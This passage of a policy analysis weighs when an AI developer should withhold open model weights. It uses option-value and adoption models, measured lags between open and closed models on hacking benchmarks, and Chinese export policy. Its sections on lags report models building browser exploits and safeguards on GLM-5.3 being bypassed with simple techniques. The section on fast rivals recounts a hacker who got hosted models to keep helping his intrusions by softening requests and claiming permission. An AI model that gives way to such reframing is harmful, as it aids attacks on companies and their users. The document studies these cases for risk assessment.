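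Risk aversion gives a different reason to hold back. Suppose the developer counts every unit of harm double, because it dreads causing a disaster more than it values doing good. Release then has an expected value of 8 − 12 = −4 per period, so the developer would refuse to publish on today's evidence even if it expected to learn nothing more. That attitude may be reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the value of learning or on irreversibility.

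At a 20% chance of danger, the calculation favors waiting, as does a precautionary rule such as "publish nothing until somebody has shown it to be safe". At 10%, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9, so the calculation favors release while the rule still forbids it. The calculation also favors releasing a model that passed the 80% test, which a strict rule might not allow. They differ most when nothing more can be learned, because the rule then keeps the weights closed indefinitely, whereas the calculation favors deciding now on the evidence available.

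Someone who fears a pandemic may have good reasons for wanting a stricter rule than average outcomes would justify. Averages are an unreliable guide if the worst outcome is bad enough or the probabilities are little more than guesses. But a stricter rule needs its own defence, because the option value of waiting does not justify it.

### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In its model, each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they go on suffering damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. A risk-neutral planner chooses when each sector switches. Every year without a disaster makes the planner a little more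 confident that none is coming, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

The planner should move a sector to the new technology when the gain today exceeds

μ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if that belief is true, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. Acemoglu and Lensman try starting values of 20%, 5% and 50%, whose product is 0.5% a year. They assume damage of one to five times a sector's output. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%.

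Faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption, largely because a disaster could cause a lasting loss that grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, an annual loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is $500. The benefits grow too, but a short delay forfeits only a small part of them, while a disaster can spoil everything that follows. When the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption instead.

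The decades-long timescales in these results don't transfer to model weights, because they depend on a disaster that takes 20 years on average to appear and damage that grows forever. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the probability of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. A developer testing for hacking skills may learn more than that in a month. Published weights also don't improve by themselves, although people can fine-tune them and run them more cheaply. The harm may end once defenders catch up. A developer can't test the effects of publishing weights on just a tenth of the economy, so a gradual release requires hosted access or selected recipients.

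The reason for caution does carry over. Acemoglu and Lensman call it a precautionary motive, although their planner is indifferent to risk. If a dangerous model would do more harm in later periods than in the first, the first period's benefits are small compared with the value of finding out whether the model is dangerous. Doubling the stakes in period two of the earlier example raises the value of releasing now from 4 to 6 and the value of waiting from 8 to 16.

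That conclusion depends on learning that happens without adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people can discover a harm only through use. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful equals the extent of its adoption, so it is zero if nobody uses the technology.

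Gans concludes that when adoption is reversible, society should generally adopt sooner in order to learn, even if it is somewhat pessimistic. The same holds in the earlier example if the developer can recall the weights. At a 30% chance of danger, publishing them would lose 2 on average in period one but gain 7 on average in period two, because the developer would keep only a safe model in circulation.

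When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner in Gans's model more cautious than one who expects to learn nothing, because a modest start can reveal a problem before everyone is stuck with it. A mildly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise have stayed out, may adopt a little to learn. Under Gans's assumptions and with the numbers from the two-period example, the best first step would be to adopt at two-thirds of full scale. That is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for adopting fully at once and 2 for holding back.

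A developer can't publish weights at two-thirds of full scale, so it has to choose between 4 and 2. If public release is the only way to learn about the danger, it should publish this model today. This is the theory's best case for early release, and it holds only if release already has a positive expected value and private testing and hosted use would reveal almost nothing.

The second of these is doubtful for many of the dangers that worry people most. Gans thinks lab learning works where the lab resembles the world, as it does for medicines and building materials, and works less well where people adapt their behaviour. A model's ability to exploit software flaws is largely technical, and testers can measure much of it, but the effect of cheap, private, unmonitored copies on fraud depends on what fraudsters decide to do. Hosted access falls in between, because the use is real but the users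 know they may be watched.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy that covers both kinds of case. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires an experiment in a sandbox, a restricted setting for trying out the system. It then uses the results of any experiment to decide between public release and withdrawal. For weights, withdrawal is possible only if the participants in the experiment never receive copies they could pass on.

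The result also depends on whose benefits and harms are counted. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, a developer that counted the full benefit of 10 but only half of the harm would value releasing now at 10 and waiting at 8. It would publish, which would be the right choice from its own point of view. Waiting becomes the better choice for the developer only when it counts more than two-thirds of the harm. A developer's honest calculation can therefore give the wrong answer for the public, and a regulator that asks to see the calculation should check how much of the harm it includes.

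*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that chooses when to make cheap, reversible patches to its AI product and when to make a costly change of direction. The company also chooses how often to publish test results that signal performance and safety, and may stop publishing shortly before a major change. Irreversibility in this model is the cost of undoing a product change. The model may help explain the rhythm of commercial releases, but it does not cover the decision to withhold weights or estimate what a developer gains by keeping them private for another year.

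## Estimate how soon others will publish a comparable model

The two-period example assumes that the public has no equally capable model while the developer withholds its own. But another company may publish one halfway through the wait, and the delay then prevents much less harm. How likely this is depends on the replication lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Recent estimates range from two to ten months. Much of this spread comes from differences in what people tested and how they measured the lag, so a developer can narrow the range by using the estimates closest to the capability it is worried about.

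### Matching models by score

To measure a lag, a researcher picks a test run on both open and closed models and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Its weights were published on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,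 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

This method makes open models look somewhat closer than they are. Suppose one closed model scores 300 in January, another scores 340 in May, and an open model scores 310 in August. The first closed model to score at least 310 was May's, so the measured lag is three months. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know how long that particular model would stay unmatched. January's model stayed unmatched for seven months, and May's will stay unmatched for more than three, since no open model has equalled it yet.

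Another method avoids part of this problem. The researcher sets fixed marks, such as every 5% on a test, and measures the time between a closed model first passing each mark and an open model doing so. This counts the marks that an open model jumps over. It still leaves out marks that only closed models have passed, including the highest ones reached by the best closed models of the day. Both methods therefore measure the lag only for closed models that open ones have already caught up with.

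### General ability

The research group Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap was about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points.

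An extra month is a small change given how rough the matching is. GLM-5.1, an open model from Z.ai, came out in April 2026 and scored 149.94, while GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier. If GPT-5 had scored a tenth of a point less, the match would have moved to a later model and the lag would have been shorter. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 is about 147.5 to 157.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for Z.ai's next model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written,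 so developers' own scores deserve little weight in an estimate of the lag.

### Hacking

AISI's July 2026 study of cyber capability used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 need ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

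The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

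CAISI ran different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, which gives a lag of just over four months. Because two institutes agree, the figure is less likely to depend on one choice of tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

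Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while two closed models had finished it in six and seven. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is much less certain than their estimates for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

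The newest measurement is from October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 led the open models on a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

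### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. It was one of the two models that showed the jump in hacking ability, which AISI was unsure open models would repeat. It is the best available example for a developer worried about a sudden advance.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives a partial answer. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), which puts their release almost five months after Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and say that models with similar capabilities "have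 now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about such models. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to exaggerate how good a cheaper rival is.

Whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview depends on the standard. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165, so Lambert (2026) overstates the case in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* by saying that GLM-5.3 crosses the same threshold "by all measures". Abdullahi (2026) words the comparison more carefully in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. In tests of long attacks, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese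 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

An open model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months. For hacking as a whole, no open model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index by mid-October, more than six months after its announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after these tests and may have closed the gap.

The remaining difference may not matter to someone who only needs to exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop.

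### Why the figures differ

How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by capability. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on Raschka's general index 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, however, CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32%, well below GPT-5.5's 41%. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A general index averages over these differences, so a developer worried about biology or fraud can't assume that the lag in that area is close to the average.

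CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the estimate also depends on the difficulty of the test and on whether model developers could have seen the questions.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Public | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 89.6% |
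| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building browser exploits (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models answer nearly every mathematics question correctly, so measuring the lag with that test would suggest there is hardly any. The gap is widest on the hard tests. It is large even on ExploitBench, which is public, so the result on PortBench may be due as much to that test's difficulty as to its secrecy.

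The measured lag seems to depend on whether a benchmark's questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months when the questions were private and 4 to 6 months when they were public. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train on public questions, by accident or design, and their models then do worse on questions they haven't seen. If so, the 8 to 10 month lag is the better guide to performance in real use.

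Some of that difference may come from flaws in the private tests. Private testers often use an outside company to host the open model, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score unnoticed. Several of the tests were also not entirely private, which may have helped closed models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem with GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Its overall estimate of a six-month lag may therefore be a fair compromise between the public and private figures.

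The lag tends to be longer on long tasks. V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated network. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 19% chance of completing 32 steps without a mistake, while at 98% the chance is 52%. A small difference in skill on short tasks can become a large difference in the chance of finishing a long attack. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

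Comparing models at equal cost, however, would shorten the lag on tasks that the open models can complete at least some of the time, because AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money, and the open models are cheaper. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated network. At that rate, if attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success, while a closed model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. But more attempts only help with tasks that a model sometimes completes. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, so nobody knows how many attempts it would need.

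Whether the lag seems to be shrinking can depend on the choice of index. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the main Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months and that much of the apparent catching up had happened in coding. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

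Finally, estimates of the lag use different end dates. Epoch counted its 6 to 7 months back from October. GPT-5.4 was a little under six months old at the end of August, when Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. A developer should count to the date of release, since that is when the public got the capability.

### What a lag leaves out

A lag describes the best open model running on adequate hardware, and a particular attacker may get the capability earlier or later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A teenager with a gaming computer may therefore wait several months longer than a gang that rents servers, and that difference can change who gains from withholding. An attacker may also prefer a weaker model whose safeguards are easier to bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards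 between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. For a criminal who cannot bypass Claude's safeguards, GLM-5.3 is already more useful, even though it scores lower.

Release dates also don't show how long developers had their models before releasing them. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company was seven months ahead. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models. A developer that has just finished training a model and offers no hosted access may therefore have longer than the usual lag before anyone matches that model.

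Rivals can also learn from a hosted model by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers, but only if they can query it. Almost all the measured lags come from closed models that the public could query, so they may underestimate the lag for a model that nobody outside the company has used. But a rival may already have a finished model of its own, as Z.ai did for two weeks in August, and could publish it at any time.

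There is little evidence on whether rivals copy sudden jumps as fast as steady progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch the first closed model halved from each era to the next. That finding rests on only two comparisons and depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose to represent each era. Still, their account suggests that the average lag measured during a quiet period will be too short an estimate just after a leap.

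Other developers took somewhere between five months and more than six to match Mythos Preview, which is within the range for ordinary progress. That is one case, in a field where developers can test automatically whether an attack worked and use the results as a training signal. A jump in a model's ability to plan a biological attack would be harder to copy that way, because nobody can check the results safely or quickly.

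### From a range of lags to a rate

A developer can turn this evidence into a usable estimate for one capability as follows.

1. Define the capability precisely enough to test. "Good at hacking" is too vague. "Takes over a 20-machine office network with no active defenders in at least half of its attempts" is usable. By that standard Kimi K3 is not comparable with the leading closed models, but it would be if a single success were enough.
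2. Find the first model that met the standard and the day outsiders could first use it. If the developer's own model is the first, the clock starts when it opens hosted access.
3. Collect lags for the most similar capability, giving preference to independent testers, private questions and tasks as long as the real ones. Use a general index only if there is nothing closer.
4. Include the closed models that no open model has matched. If one has been ahead for eight months, its lag is at least eight months.
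5. Choose a short, a middle and a long lag, and do the rest of the calculation with all three.

For a new hacking capability, four months is a reasonable short lag, since AISI and CAISI both found about that for GLM-5.2. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, close to the lag on Epoch's hacking index and to AISI's result on the simulated network. Ten months is the top of the range for private benchmarks and AISI's tests in 2025. The range should be wider for biology, where there is much less public evidence.

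The replication rate, λ, is 12 divided by the average lag in months, so an average lag of four months gives λ = 3 a year. At that rate, the chance that someone publishes a comparable model in any short period is about three times that period's share of a year, or roughly 6% in a week. Over a longer wait of t years, the chance is 1 − e^(−λt), so a rate of 3 a year does not mean a 300% chance.

| Average lag | λ per year | Chance within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
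|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 53% | 78% | 95% |
| 6 months | 2 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 months | 1.2 | 26% | 45% | 70% |

Even with the short lag, there is a 22% chance that no one else will publish a comparable model while a developer waits six months. With the long lag, the chance is 55%. Both estimates assume that the companies that catch up will keep publishing their weights, which DeepSeek's new policy puts in some doubt.

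The formula also assumes that the chance of a match is the same every week, which is not quite true. With λ = 3 it gives a 22% chance of a match in the first month, yet the shortest lag that Raschka names is 64 days. Training a model takes time, so the table probably overstates the risk of a match for a developer who plans to wait only three or four weeks.

A constant rate also leaves out the progress rivals have already made, which matters when a developer's model is not the first of its kind. If a closed model reached the same level five months ago, a lag of six months leaves one month to wait, and a lag of ten months leaves five. A lag of four months would have ended a month ago, so that estimate has already turned out wrong. The developer should calculate λ from the remaining waits, which give values between 2.4 and 12, rather than from the full lag.

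Averaging the rates is another easy mistake. It is safer to work out what waiting is worth at each rate and then average the results. If a developer thinks lags of 3 and 12 months are equally likely, the rates are 4 and 1 per year. Their average, 2.5, corresponds to a wait of less than five months, although the average lag is seven and a half months.

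## Work out how fast the option loses value

Many people conclude from the short lags that withholding weights is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". As evidence, Uren cites a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

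OALABS Research examined the hacker's files from a server he had used for the attacks. His instructions to the models were often vague, and the models supplied much of the skill he lacked. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by toning down the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren writes that by June 2026 the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine.

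Withholding the weights of Opus 4.5 did not stop this man, because he used the hosted version, and within seven months of its release he could have had a free substitute. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, similarly argues that government restrictions may become less effective as open models catch up. It cites XBOW, which makes an automated hacking tool for security tests and thought GLM-5.2 would have counted as the next Mythos if it had come out six months sooner.

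In its strongest form, the objection is that if a comparable model will be public in four months, the developer can only delay criminals' access to the capability, not prevent it. The harm from month five onwards will happen anyway, and honest users go without the weights for those four months. The developer may still be testing when a rival publishes, and anything it learns after that comes too late to matter.

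Uren is right about ordinary hacking, because models good enough for it are already public. But the headline overstates the article's argument about hacking at the level of Mythos. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model that capable on a desktop computer, which implies that this was not yet possible in June. The debate about Mythos was partly about how to use the months before it becomes possible.

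A short lag also reduces the value of publishing. If a rival will publish in four months, releasing today gives the public only four extra months of benefit. The objection therefore shows that the decision matters less than it seems to, which is no reason to prefer release. The developer has to calculate which choice a short lag favours.

### The break-even delay

In the earlier example, a developer's model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If each period is a year, releasing now brings an expected flow of m = 2 a year, which is 8 of benefit minus 6 of harm. Releasing only if the model proves safe brings an expected flow of s = 8 a year. The developer needs T years to learn whether the model is dangerous and publishes nothing until then.

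Both flows shrink over time, for two reasons. Once a rival publishes a model with the same benefits and harms, the public has them whatever the developer does, so the developer's choice matters only until then. At a replication rate of λ, the chance that no rival has published after t years is e^(−λt). The benefits and harms also shrink through discounting and obsolescence, at the fading rate ρ, which leaves a fraction e^(−ρt) after t years. Together, the two effects leave e^(−(λ+ρ)t) of the original flow.

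Adding up what remains over all future years gives the two values to compare:

- Release now: m / (λ + ρ)
- Wait T years, then release only if safe: s × e^(−(λ+ρ)T) / (λ + ρ)

Waiting is better when s × e^(−(λ+ρ)T) is greater than m. Taking logarithms gives the condition

T < ln(s/m) / (λ + ρ)

The right-hand side is the break-even delay, the longest delay that is still better than releasing at once. It is only an upper limit, because a developer that gets its answer sooner should act on it sooner. Here s/m is 4 and ln 4 is about 1.39. With ρ = 1, meaning the stakes halve roughly every eight months, the results are as follows.

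| Replication rate λ | Release now | Wait two months | Gain from waiting | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival ever publishes) | 2.00 | 6.77 | 4.77 | 16.6 months |
| 1 (one year on average) | 1.00 | 2.87 | 1.87 | 8.3 months |
| 3 (four months on average) | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 4.2 months |

The objection is correct that fast rivals reduce the value of waiting. They cut the gain from a two-month delay by almost nine-tenths and the break-even delay by three-quarters. But even at λ = 3, when there is a 39% chance that a rival publishes within two months, waiting that long is worth about twice as much as releasing now. Waiting still has value when the lag is short, as long as the developer learns faster than its rivals catch up.

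The choice of ρ = 1 is only an illustration, and it matters less when rivals are fast. If ρ were 0.5, the break-even delay would double to 33 months with no rivals, but with λ = 3 it would rise only from 4.2 months to 4.8.

If the developer knows that a rival will publish in exactly four months, the break-even delay falls to about 2.9 months. Releasing now is then worth 2 × (1 − e^(−1/3)), or 0.57, and waiting T years is worth 8 × (e^(−T) − e^(−1/3)), which equals 0.57 when T is 0.24. The break-even delay is longer, at 4.2 months, when four months is only the average lag, because there is then a 37% chance (at λ = 3) that nobody has published after four months, and a long study can still be worthwhile in those cases.

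The limit also depends heavily on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

| Chance of danger | m | s | Break-even, λ = 0 | Break-even, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 4.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 16.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 24% | 0.4 | 7.6 | 35.3 months | 8.8 months |
| 25% or more | 0 or less | 7.5 or less | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, immediate release brings no gain or does net harm, so any delay beats it, however fast the rivals are. At a 50% chance of danger and λ = 3, releasing now loses 2.5 on average before a rival makes the decision irrelevant. The objection that others will publish within months does not justify that loss. At a 10% chance of danger, the objection nearly succeeds, since few serious studies take less than five weeks.

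For average lags of four, six and ten months, the break-even delays are 4.2, 5.5 and 7.6 months. A developer that thinks these three lags are equally likely should average the gains across them at each possible delay. The average stays positive up to almost exactly six months. This is longer than the 5.5-month break-even delay for the six-month lag because the decision has larger consequences when rivals are slow.

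### Fast rivals make fast tests valuable

With no rivals, cutting a study from four months to two raises the gain from waiting from 3.73 to 4.77. At λ = 3, the same cut raises it from 0.03 to 0.53. A developer that expects rivals to match its model soon should therefore be willing to spend a lot to finish the study faster, for instance by hiring more testers or preparing the tests while the model is still training.

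It should also accept a less accurate test if that test is quick. At λ = 3, a perfect test that takes four months gains 0.03. A test that takes one month, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones gains 0.57, even though it reduces s from 8 to 6. The test that catches only half of dangerous models and wrongly flags a fifth of safe ones did not justify waiting a whole period in the earlier example, but it gains 0.11 if it takes a month, because a short wait loses little value.

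These figures don't include the risk that a hurried test gives the developer false confidence. A developer who believes a test catches 80% of dangerous models when it really catches 30% will publish too readily after a pass.

### Where the formula can mislead

The phrase "only the date" can describe two different situations. In the earlier example, criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If defenders always need 24 months from the first public release to stop them, the total is $240 million whenever the release happens, and a four-month delay only postpones the damage. But if defenders have already started work and will be ready 24 months from today, the same delay prevents $40 million of damage. The formula describes this second situation. In the first, the objection is nearly right, and delay achieves little unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

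The formula also uses the same rate of decline for benefits and harms. But a dangerous model may become cheaper to run while honest users move on to better ones, so that the harm lasts longer than the benefit. Then m is lower than it looks, and the developer can wait longer. If the rival's model is less capable than the developer's, part of what is at stake in the developer's decision remains after the rival publishes, which also favours waiting.

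The most important assumption is that rivals publish the model even if it is dangerous. Suppose instead that they also test their models and withhold every dangerous one. In the example, with λ = 3 for safe models, the benefits of releasing now are worth 8/4 = 2. The expected harm is 6/1 = 6, because only the fading rate reduces it. Releasing now is therefore worth 2 − 6 = −4, compared with 0.5 when rivals publish everything.

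Immediate release is worth more than nothing here only if someone else would publish a dangerous model of this kind within six months on average, though one reckless company would be enough. A developer therefore needs to know how soon a rival would publish a model with the dangerous capability, perhaps after the rival's own testers or government had noticed the danger. The average lag for all open models doesn't measure that.

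### Whether rivals will publish what they match

A company that matches a model might not publish its weights. If companies match a model at a rate of 3 a year but publish only half of the matching models, λ is 1.5 and the break-even delay rises from 4.2 months to 6.7. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so λ depends largely on a few Chinese companies and on what Beijing allows.

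In spring 2026 those companies seemed to be moving away from releasing their weights. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Z.ai did not release the weights of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to their need to make money. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and MiniMax had gone public and faced more pressure to satisfy shareholders, while ByteDance had always kept its models closed. Alibaba's next top model, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Alibaba as giving away its smaller models and charging for its best ones.

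That trend no longer held by August. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Alibaba then released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, within a week of unveiling it. It was the first model in Alibaba's top tier that anyone could download, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, although the open version handles only text. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Baidu's earlier move from a closed strategy to publishing some of its flagship models. Companies change their minds about publishing weights within months, in both directions, so the latest announcement is a poor guide to the next six months.

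*Open Weight Durability*, a blog post by a researcher who would like open releases to continue, gives a more general reason to doubt that they will. Training large models is expensive, and the post argues that open releases do not pay for themselves. It says companies make them because investors are generous, regulation is lax, openness brings prestige, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The author doubts that a Chinese company would release a model that beat Claude and GPT.

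This is plausible, but it affects the value of waiting less than it might seem to. By the time a follower matches a withheld model, better closed models usually exist, so the follower is still behind and still has a follower's reasons to publish. The same applies to DeepSeek's December policy, which is strictest for models that reach the frontier in some area of risk. A company six months behind might pass the policy's review quite easily. Withholding weights at the frontier would lengthen the lag most after a sudden leap that nobody had yet surpassed.

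### What Beijing might do

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government could stop open-weight releases. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Openness has put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped start-ups attract investors and talent. It also suits companies that have too few chips to serve many users while training the next model, and it undercuts American rivals' prices.

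Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance those gains against security. In a July speech, President Xi called for both more open source and stronger safeguards. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see an emerging compromise in which companies can release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

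On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) gives the main targets in its title. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The rules would cover deploying abroad models that contain restricted technology. They would not cover foreign use of a Chinese model through an app, a website or a developer's servers, so hosted access would be less restricted than publication.

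According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry also said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft controls would not cover technology that is already public. This exemption resembles the American one for published weights, so the controls could affect only future releases.

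Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that AI companies could carry on "as usual". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

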